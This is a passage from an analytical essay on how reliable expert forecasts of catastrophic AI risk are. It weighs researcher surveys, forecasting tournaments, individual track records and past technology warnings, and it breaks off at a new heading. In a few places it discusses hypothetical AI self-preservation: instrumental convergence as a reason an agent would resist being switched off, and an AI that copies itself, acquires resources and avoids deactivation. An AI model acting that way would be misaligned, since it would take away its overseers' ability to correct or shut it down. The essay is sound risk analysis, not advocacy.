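A rough calculation shows how many sceptics would have to be missing to change the result. On the longer question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%. Suppose that a fraction a of everyone contacted stayed away because they thought the danger absurd, and that all the other non-respondents had the same range of opinions as the respondents. The true share giving at least 5% would then be

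(1 − a) × 58%

which falls to 50% when a is about 14%. The median would therefore drop below 5% only if more than about one in six non-respondents had stayed away for this reason.

In 2024 Grace gave non-respondents a quick way to say why they were declining. Only twelve gave a reason, and two of them mentioned, among other reasons, bad consequences they expected from such research. That is one in six, but twelve people are far too few to settle the matter. Grace thinks it unlikely that even 10% of non-respondents declined for this reason. At 10%, the share giving 5% or more would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be at least 5%. The 2024 median of 10% is much more fragile. Only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, so missing sceptics amounting to 2% of the people contacted would bring that share down to half.

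People who already feared AI may also have been more eager to take part. To check, Grace looked separately at respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, because they were unlikely to have joined out of fear. Their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

If respondents who can't remember thinking about the question before give the same median as everyone else, that is good evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the result, but it also makes the result less informative. These respondents have little to go on except general impressions, which they will share with colleagues who read the same news, so the median may contain little specialist knowledge. Grace says the forecasts are rough. She argues for publishing them partly because they disprove the claim that nobody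 who works in AI is worried, and rough answers are enough to do that.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that junior people, who get less email, are more likely to reply. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes, so having too many junior respondents should not have changed the average much. They also found that women were 66% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and gave lower probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so having too few of them would have made the average for those outcomes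 slightly too low.

Some people were never invited to respond. Mitchell noted that the list of venues left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. AI Impacts says that its 2024 survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less and less at these venues. An engineer such as Coxon would have been invited only if he had published at one of them in 2023. The average is therefore mostly the opinion of people without inside access to the most advanced systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers aren't necessarily less worried about risk, since people who expect AI to become very powerful may also expect it to be very dangerous.

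### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, surveyed a broader group. They collected the names of 165,226 authors who had posted AI papers on a large online archive since 2020, including social scientists and people who only apply AI in other fields. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 usable responses amount to 4.3% of the invitations.

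AI Impacts criticizes O'Donovan and colleagues' survey for its low response rate and for not reporting any attempt to measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities, as AI Impacts does, treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Their own main question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended, so it didn't prompt respondents to think of extinction.

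The disadvantage of an open question is that somebody has to sort the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues put the 3,718 replies into 51 categories, with up to three categories for each reply. Existential risk got 3.4%, but even the largest category, malicious use, got only 10.6%. Several neighbouring worries had categories of their own: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). With existential risk, these add up to 12%. That total may count some replies twice, and it includes milder worries, such as a loss of meaning when machines do people's work. The share of researchers most worried about losing control of AI is thus somewhere between 3.4% and 12%, depending on how one draws the boundary. (Merging the categories for malicious, mistaken, excessive and uncritical use in the same way gives nearly 25%.)

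Neither 3.4% nor 12% can be compared with AI Impacts' median probability. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 10%, the share naming it as their greatest worry could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how much they worried about other things. If 3.4% of researchers thought extinction was certain and the rest thought it was impossible, the median probability would be zero.

AI Impacts also asked its respondents how much concern various dangers deserved over the next thirty years, and their answers were much closer to those in the London survey. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 83% thought the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought so about a powerful AI with wrongly set goals. In both surveys, more researchers worried about what people will do with AI than about AI escaping control.

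Of the London respondents, 87% said AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks. As with the nanotechnology developers, the survey can't show why. AI Impacts found a similar attitude in 2023, when 55% of those it asked said people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can believe this and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, because she may think the public fears the wrong things.

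### Distance and enchantment

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the hypothesis that "distance lends enchantment", or that a technology looks more impressive to people further from the research. They add that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain.

Most of their data suggests the opposite. The British public is further from AI research than the researchers are, but only 57% of the public thought the benefits at least balanced the risks, compared with 87% of researchers. In the same official poll, 36% of the public said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives. Less than 1% of researchers agreed. The researchers also do not appear more uncertain than the public. When asked which text and images companies should be free to use for training AI, 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers.

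A better test would compare researchers with each other. O'Donovan and colleagues asked how much each respondent's job involved AI, but they analysed worries by gender, employer and opinions instead. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to name hype as their greatest worry (7% compared with 4%). This would support the hypothesis if people in firms are closer to the technology, but it is a small difference on a single item.

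The conclusion that distance from the research makes people more enthusiastic about AI could still be true of people the survey left out. The committed users in MacKenzie's certainty trough might be investors, executives and government officials, and a pessimistic public would match his distrustful outsiders. Testing this would require asking the people who fund and buy AI the same questions.

### Familiarity with the arguments

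Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is one of the few attempts to find out why researchers disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. According to his summary, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. They may think the risks deserve attention but get too much of it, or that only specialists need to worry.

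Field also asked the experts how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals. A machine meant to cure cancer and one meant to win at chess would both fail if someone switched them off, so each has a reason to prevent this, even though nobody gave it a goal of survival. Only 21% of the experts said they knew the concept well or knew a fair amount about it, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field's summary wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the concept.

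People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People may also become familiar with the research because they are already worried, rather than the reverse.

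A handful of people could produce a correlation this weak. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a fellowship in AI safety. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6, and everyone else averaged about 3.3. Suppose that they also averaged 3.5 on the familiarity scale, which ran from 0 to 4, while everyone else averaged 1.1. With standard deviations of about 1.2 for agreement and 1.3 for familiarity, the difference between the two groups would by itself give a correlation of

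−(0.09 × 0.91 × 2.4 × 1.7) / (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ −0.21

even if familiarity made no difference within either group. The familiarity averages are invented, but they fit the results that Field reports. Nearly all of his correlation could therefore come from about ten people who study these ideas for a living.

Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who warns about the technology, and another was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. If ignorance were keeping people calm, the warnings should have made them more concerned. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance and were similar whichever text people had read. This is weak evidence against Field's explanation, because only 87 people got past the reading stage, about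 22 for each text, and a few minutes with an excerpt teaches people little.

AI Impacts surveyed many more people on a related question. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities of catastrophe similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. So if studying the subject makes researchers more worried, the effect is probably modest.

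Researchers can also hold an idea without knowing its name. In Field's sample, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of the sample didn't know the term. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defined AI safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust. The machine-learning researchers in its sample reported moderate familiarity with AI safety, and 68% wanted the field to give it higher priority. Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning. Calling the worried researchers ignorant on that basis would be about as weak an argument as calling the calm ones ignorant.

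### Eminent researchers, safety researchers and laboratory staff

A broad survey gives Hinton's answer the same weight as a first-year doctoral student's. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom polled eminent people as a separate group, called the "TOP100", but that survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates all the systems under debate today. A list of 100 people would also yield only 15 answers at the 15% response rate of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, so one person changing sides would move the result by almost seven percentage points. The finding that seniority made little difference in 2023 rests on a much larger sample, but thousands of researchers are senior without being leading practitioners.

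Polls of safety researchers have the opposite problem, since they reach people who know the arguments well but who mostly chose the work because they were already worried. Suppose that in a field of 10,000 researchers, 2,000 put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the other 8,000 put it at 2%, for an average of 7.6%. If one in ten of the worried researchers and one in 200 of the others go into safety, the safety community has 200 worried members and 40 calm ones. Its average is about 25%, even though nobody has learned anything since choosing a career. The average among those who stayed in other work barely changes, to 7.2%. Career choice can therefore badly distort a poll of a small specialty while barely affecting a poll of the whole field. But real safety researchers do learn things after they join, and a single poll can't separate what they learned from what they believed at the start.

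Volunteers can differ from the field even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience before a Harvard event on AI risk, using a version of AI Impacts' general question. Their average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean of 16.2% in 2023. The gap may partly reflect that the audience were not AI researchers, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, but people who spend an evening hearing about AI risk are also likely to be unusually worried about it.

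Interviews with insiders have similar limits. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of videos in which Palisade Research, a non-profit, questioned current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic about the dangers of AI. Palisade admits that the sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. At the time of the article, it had released only 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviews were about that subject, which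 presumably brought it to mind more readily than the blank text box given to the London respondents.

All the large surveys are also old by the standards of AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a more recent poll, which Cybernews conducted among 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Almost 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems, compared with the 34% in AI Impacts' latest survey who were most optimistic about slower progress. This isn't evidence that opinion has changed, because the questions differ and even a perfectly random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. In the new poll, 30% thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible.

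Outsiders can't learn from any of these samples how many of the people building the most advanced systems share the critics' fears. An AI company could pay an independent pollster to survey its whole technical staff anonymously. It could ask for probabilities in more than one wording and publish the response rate with the results. If most of the staff replied, readers would know whether someone like Coxon shares his fears with half of his former colleagues or with one in fifty.

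## How accurate experts' forecasts have been

Even a complete poll of the AI companies' staff would show only what they expect, and they could be wrong. One way to judge experts' expectations is to compare their earlier forecasts with what happened. The best-known comparison of this kind is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost 20 years, he collected political and economic forecasts from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years' experience in their specialties.

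Collins's *Expert Political Judgment* describes a typical question, in which an expert divided ten points among three outcomes according to how likely each was. For example, a government might lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger at the next election. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that experts made about 29,000 predictions in total, while A Medley of Potpourri's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) counts 82,361 probability estimates. The two figures are roughly compatible because a question with three outcomes needs three estimates.

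The experts forecast badly. Collins adds in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that other people did even worse and that simple algorithms beat the experts. Specialty, years of experience and access to classified information, which some of the experts had, made no difference to accuracy. The result for classified information counts against trusting insiders because they know secrets, although a secret about one government's plans may have had little bearing on most of the questions.

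*Ditch the 'Experts'* (Colvin, 2006), an article in Fortune magazine, reported Tetlock's finding that more famous experts made less accurate forecasts. His explanation was that experts who fitted everything into one big idea made bolder and worse forecasts than those who drew on many ideas, and that the media prefer bold forecasts. Fame here meant media attention rather than scientific eminence, so Hinton's Turing Award doesn't put him in the group Tetlock found less accurate. But most people hear insiders' warnings through the same media, which may favor bold engineers as they do bold political commentators.

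How far these results apply to technical fields depends on the question being forecast. Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005) objects that Tetlock asked about controversial matters and so did not show that experts are overconfident about their field's core findings. A reader there adds that people want forecasts mainly on questions that are hard to predict. An engineer who calculates the load that will break a beam uses a tested theory and can check the answer by breaking one. Weather forecasters also have good theories and learn the next day whether they were right, and their forecasts have improved enough to save lives. But a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe also depends on what companies, governments and criminals will do with it, and on that part an AI researcher is in much the same position as Tetlock's experts.

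### The persuasion tournament

Tetlock later helped organize a test closer to the AI dispute, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the tournament had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and similar risks. The other 80 were superforecasters, chosen for their record of accurate forecasts on many subjects rather than for knowledge of a field. All participants forecast alone, then argued in teams, and could win money for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

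In the first round, the median AI expert gave a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. After months of argument, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that this was about the only convergence worth mentioning, and that news during the tournament might explain it.

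Karger read the arguments as they came in. In some, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the risk, a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence, and neither changed their mind. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the organizers had spread the debate too thinly, over 59 questions. He also hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the participants he met. If his group was typical, the tournament mostly compared superforecasters with people who study risk, not with people who build AI.

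It is hard to tell whether these experts were more worried than experts in general. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which suggests they were. But Karger suspects the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecasters' median may be too high. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

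Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, give an unflattering explanation for the stalemate, which is that the participants most worried about AI may have looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought. These participants gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, as one would expect if people do this more freely when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. But the pattern alone can't distinguish this bias from a belief that AI will be fairly safe until it surpasses human abilities and very dangerous afterwards.

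### What the near-term questions showed

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* compares those answers with the forecasts. Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), QuALITY (comprehension of long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

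| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave the four outcomes probabilities 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would make the results about 65 times as probable on the experts' view of AI as on the superforecasters'. But all four outcomes depended on whether language models would improve quickly, so they are closer to one test than to four, and a ratio of about 3 is a safer estimate.

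The climate questions suggest that the experts' greater accuracy about AI may reflect a general habit of expecting rapid progress rather than much special insight. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts forecast faster technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

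Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did worse than both a rule that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts greatly improved accuracy, as the mathematics of averaging would suggest, but still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

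The institute also found that forecasters' near-term accuracy had close to zero correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, both for AI and for the other dangers. One reason may be that people who disagreed about 2100 had mostly agreed about 2024. Karger had expected this to muddle the results, because the early part of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line. Another possible reason is that the accuracy scores combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and bioweapons, so they measured knowledge of AI only weakly.

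Early scoring of forecasts is also biased, because some forecasts can be tested sooner than others. A forecast that AI will improve slowly fails as soon as AI improves quickly, but nobody can refute a forecast of disaster by 2100 until 2100. Early scoring will therefore tend to expose people who underestimate AI progress before it exposes people who exaggerate its dangers.

### The expert panel

The institute now also runs a panel that answers new questions about AI at regular intervals. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. The median expert still gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. About half the variation in the forecasts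 came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty, so asking a single expert how unsure she is reveals only about half of the uncertainty.

In a later round, panellists forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made up of programming contest problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one recent set, years ahead of that forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. The field average has now underestimated progress in two separate exercises.

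A system can do well on contest problems and still be of limited use at work, so forecasts of test results don't translate directly into forecasts of wider effects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a more practical measure, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the public by 2037. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, so perhaps they learned from their mistakes, though the people and the questions were not the same. Experts and superforecasters each gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree artificial general intelligence existed before 2100. If it does arrive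 by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The institute reported that the average expert on the panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) points out that the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but who expected 23% of panellists to wrongly choose "rapid", would therefore have answered 23%.

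### Four public records

The median forecast of a panel or tournament doesn't show how accurate its individual members are. But an outsider deciding whether to believe Hinton or LeCun wants to know each man's own record, and both have made checkable predictions.

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Five years later hospitals were still short of radiologists and kept hiring them. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image reading, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Software has become good at reading many kinds of scan, so his mistake was largely about how hospitals would use it.

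LeCun's best-known wrong forecast underestimated language models. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that a language model would never learn from text that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. He said this would be true even of a "GPT-5000". By 2023, ordinary chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. His broader claim, that language models alone won't lead to human-level intelligence, is still open.

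In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. He later said that the 90% forecast had come true inside Anthropic. It hadn't come true across the industry, since AI was writing only about half or less of Google's new code at that time, according to Google. Amodei hadn't said whose code he meant, so his supporters and critics could both claim to have been right.

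"AI 2027", a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, made many more predictions and gave dates for them. In February 2026 they graded the predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the less measurable predictions were on schedule. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the team's forecasts have since become slightly earlier, including the date of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

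Hinton, Amodei and "AI 2027" predicted that events would move faster than they did, and LeCun underestimated what language models would be able to do. Each error was in the direction of the forecaster's current view of the danger. This is a reason to discount both camps a little, but these examples are famous partly because they are embarrassing, and picking out only the successful forecasts could make any of these forecasters look prophetic.

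Suppose 1,000 commentators each make ten yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin. On average, one will get all ten right and about ten will get nine. If a newspaper profiles the person with the perfect record, readers will see ten successes in a row and nothing to show that they were luck. A single person who makes hundreds of predictions over a career can look just as accurate if admirers quote only the ten best.

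A fair test of a forecaster would include every forecast they made in some period, collected before anyone checked the outcomes, and a neutral judge would decide which were correct. Each forecast would need a date and a probability, because a claim like "AI may soon replace programmers" can hardly fail. The test would also compare the forecasts with other people's answers to the same questions and with a simple rule such as extending the trend, since a forecaster who predicts only what everybody expects will be right most of the time. The tournament met these conditions. "AI 2027" comes closer to meeting them than the three individuals do, but its authors scored their own forecasts.

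### From capabilities to danger

Even if a fair scoring showed that the alarmed insiders had forecast AI's abilities better than their colleagues, concluding that they are probably right about the danger too would require at least three further assumptions. Their record must reflect understanding rather than a general tendency to expect rapid progress. Their skill at forecasting a year or two ahead must carry over to forecasts decades ahead. And people must disagree about the danger mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will be.

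The climate results cast some doubt on the first premise, though they came from different experts. There is hardly any evidence on the second. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short ranges can also do so over long ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the third premise in a follow-up study that brought together 22 people with very different views of AI. It reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Karger puts the initial estimates at 25% and 0.1%. The groups barely converged, although Karger says that the participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and mostly came to understand each other's arguments.

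Yet the two groups agreed about capabilities. The concerned group gave an 88% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. If a catastrophe can come only from AI of that kind, the concerned group's initial estimate implies a 28% chance of catastrophe once such AI exists (25 / 88), and the sceptics' implies 0.11% (0.1 / 90). Convincing the sceptics that such AI was certain would therefore raise their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.1% to 0.11%. Nearly all the disagreement is about what happens once such AI exists, and a record of forecasting test scores is not direct evidence about that.

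The sceptics, however, saw a 30% chance that AI would lead to one of a broader set of very bad outcomes, including the death of at least half of humanity, within the next 1,000 years. The concerned group put the chance at 40%. So the sceptics were not confident that AI would turn out well, but mostly thought that any disaster was a long way off. If powerful AI arrives much earlier than they expected, some of that 30% risk might fall in this century. A good record of forecasting the speed of progress is therefore some evidence about the danger by 2100, but only about when a disaster might happen, not about whether AI will be controllable.

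The participants also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. The best of them would, on average, have closed only about one percentage point of the gap. One asked whether an independent body would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The sceptics said that a yes would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. For their estimates to be consistent, a no would have to lower the figure to x, where

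0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%

so x is about 0.09%. They expected, in other words, to learn almost nothing by 2030, although they had also named a discovery that should alarm them if they were wrong.

### Can anyone check such a probability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI should carry no authority in public policy, whoever gives them. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify such an estimate. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact, even though nobody has seen one, because physics relates it to thousands of smaller impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI.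 The third way is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which an outsider could trust only if the forecaster had a good track record.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't reveal skill at judging very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. They calculate that showing the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

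The Brier score barely penalizes forecasters for overestimating tiny risks, because it squares the error of each forecast. If an event doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001, for a forecast of 1% and almost zero for a forecast of one in a million. Someone who overestimates a hundred such risks 10,000-fold, by forecasting 1% for each, therefore receives a total penalty of only 0.01 if none of the events happen. Forecasting 50% instead of 60% for a single everyday event that does happen raises the penalty from 0.16 to 0.25, an increase nine times as large.

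Their conclusion is a little too strong, because researchers can check low-probability forecasts separately. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, she is probably overestimating, since the chance of this would be only about 5% (0.99^300) if her figures were right. Researchers could collect that many forecasts. They would still have to assume that a person who judges rare strikes and bankruptcies well also judges human extinction well, and Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection, that nothing else is similar enough, applies fully to that assumption.

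Waiting until 2100 won't settle the matter either. If an outsider thinks the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be right, humanity's survival should lower the chance they give the experts only from 50% to 49.3%. Some insiders' forecasts are much easier to test. A 70% chance of extinction within three years leaves a 30% chance of survival, so if humanity survives those years, an outsider who had thought that forecast and one of negligible risk equally likely to be right should lower the insider's chance of being right from 50% to 23%. But Williams reportedly made his 70% conditional on there being no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so survival would count against his forecast only if neither happened.

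The objection also applies to reassuring numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why forecasts might be too high but set aside why they might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI bear the burden of proof. A reader replies that uncertainty means the risk could be higher as well as lower. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They also say that if such estimates must be used, the superforecasters' deserve more trust, because past research found that superforecasters outperform experts. But on this tournament's near-term questions, the two groups were equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters were less accurate on AI.

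In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn, an analyst at Georgetown University, proposes reporting lower and upper probabilities to show how much is unknown. The paper's example is a six-sided die with only three faces seen, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, and as many as four could. Someone asked for a single probability of rolling a star might say one in three, based on the visible faces, which would hide how little they knew. Similarly, a 25% chance of catastrophe could come from an expert with strong evidence on both sides or from one with almost none, and asking for the lower and upper figures would show which. Those figures wouldn't settle what a government should do when the lower one is near zero and the upper one is near 100%, which is roughly the situation with AI.

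The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid judging the size of the risk by refusing to use numbers. As Karger points out, a legislature that holds hearings on AI risk has already assumed that the risk is large enough to matter, and one that ignores it has assumed the opposite. Stating the figure at least lets other people dispute it. Karger recommends working out a decision twice, once with the experts' estimate and once with the superforecasters'. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and is worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. On the experts' estimate of 3%, it removes 0.3 points and is worth adopting, but on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it removes less than 0.04 and isn't. If the measure were a tenth as expensive, it would be worth adopting on either estimate, and a government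 could adopt it without deciding whom to believe.

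## How often past warnings about technologies were right

When a decision depends on whom to believe, an outsider can check how often earlier public warnings about new technologies proved right. A high rate would be a good reason to take the next warning seriously. Two studies have counted such warnings. One found that a little over half were right. The other examined 88 supposed false alarms and accepted only four as false. The results are hard to compare because the studies define a false alarm differently. Neither study looked at insiders separately.

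### Mazur's 31 warnings

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the engineer and sociologist Allan Mazur re-examined 31 health warnings that Americans heard between 1948 and 1971, on subjects including fluoridated water, the insecticide DDT, nuclear weapons tests and birth-control pills. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, according to a review in *Resources*, the magazine of the institute that published the book. Mazur took the warnings from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, whose team had found more than 200 episodes in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public, and had studied 45 in detail.

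Mazur judged each warning true or false by what scientists knew about the hazard some 30 years later. This works only if scientists mostly come to agree, as they now agree that the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans destroy the ozone layer. The method's advantage is that Lawless had chosen the cases by 1977, before many of the answers were clear, so neither man could fill the list with warnings that turned out the way he wanted. Its main drawback is that every warning has to be classed as true or false, even one that exaggerates a real hazard tenfold.

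Mazur then looked for signs that readers at the time could have used to decide which warnings to believe. The best sign was the warning's source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was not already full of health scares. Those hyped by campaigners or journalists were as likely to be true as those that got routine coverage, so hype had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

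With only 31 cases, the finding about sources depends on a few verdicts. Suppose 12 of 14 warnings from scientists were true (86%) and 6 of 17 from everyone else (35%), a ratio of 2.4. If Mazur had misjudged one of the scientists' warnings and two of the others, the true rates could be 79% and 47%, a ratio of 1.7. He also looked for the signs after he had reached his verdicts, and trying several possible signs on a small set of cases may turn up one that fits by luck. Applying the signs to a new set of warnings would test this.

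Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which turned the public against DDT, was the most famous warning on the list, and it had neither of the two good signs. Carson had some scientific training, but Mazur classed her as a citizen because she wrote as a journalist, not as a researcher at an institution. The book also came out soon after two other alarms, a false one about cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

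Mazur's result about scientists isn't evidence that insider criticism is reliable. A toxicologist who reports that a pesticide harms birds is doing her normal job. She probably had no part in making the pesticide, and she risks little by reporting the harm. A chemist at the pesticide company who told a newspaper the same thing would be an insider, but he wouldn't be reporting ordinary research, so Mazur's finding doesn't show how far to trust his claim. The scientists' warnings may have been more reliable because they came with data that colleagues could check. If so, an insider who publishes test results is more like Mazur's scientists than one who gives an interview. Hinton and Bengio are eminent scientists, but their estimates of the chance of extinction are opinions about the future, not measurements, and have reached the public amid many other alarms about AI.

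### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

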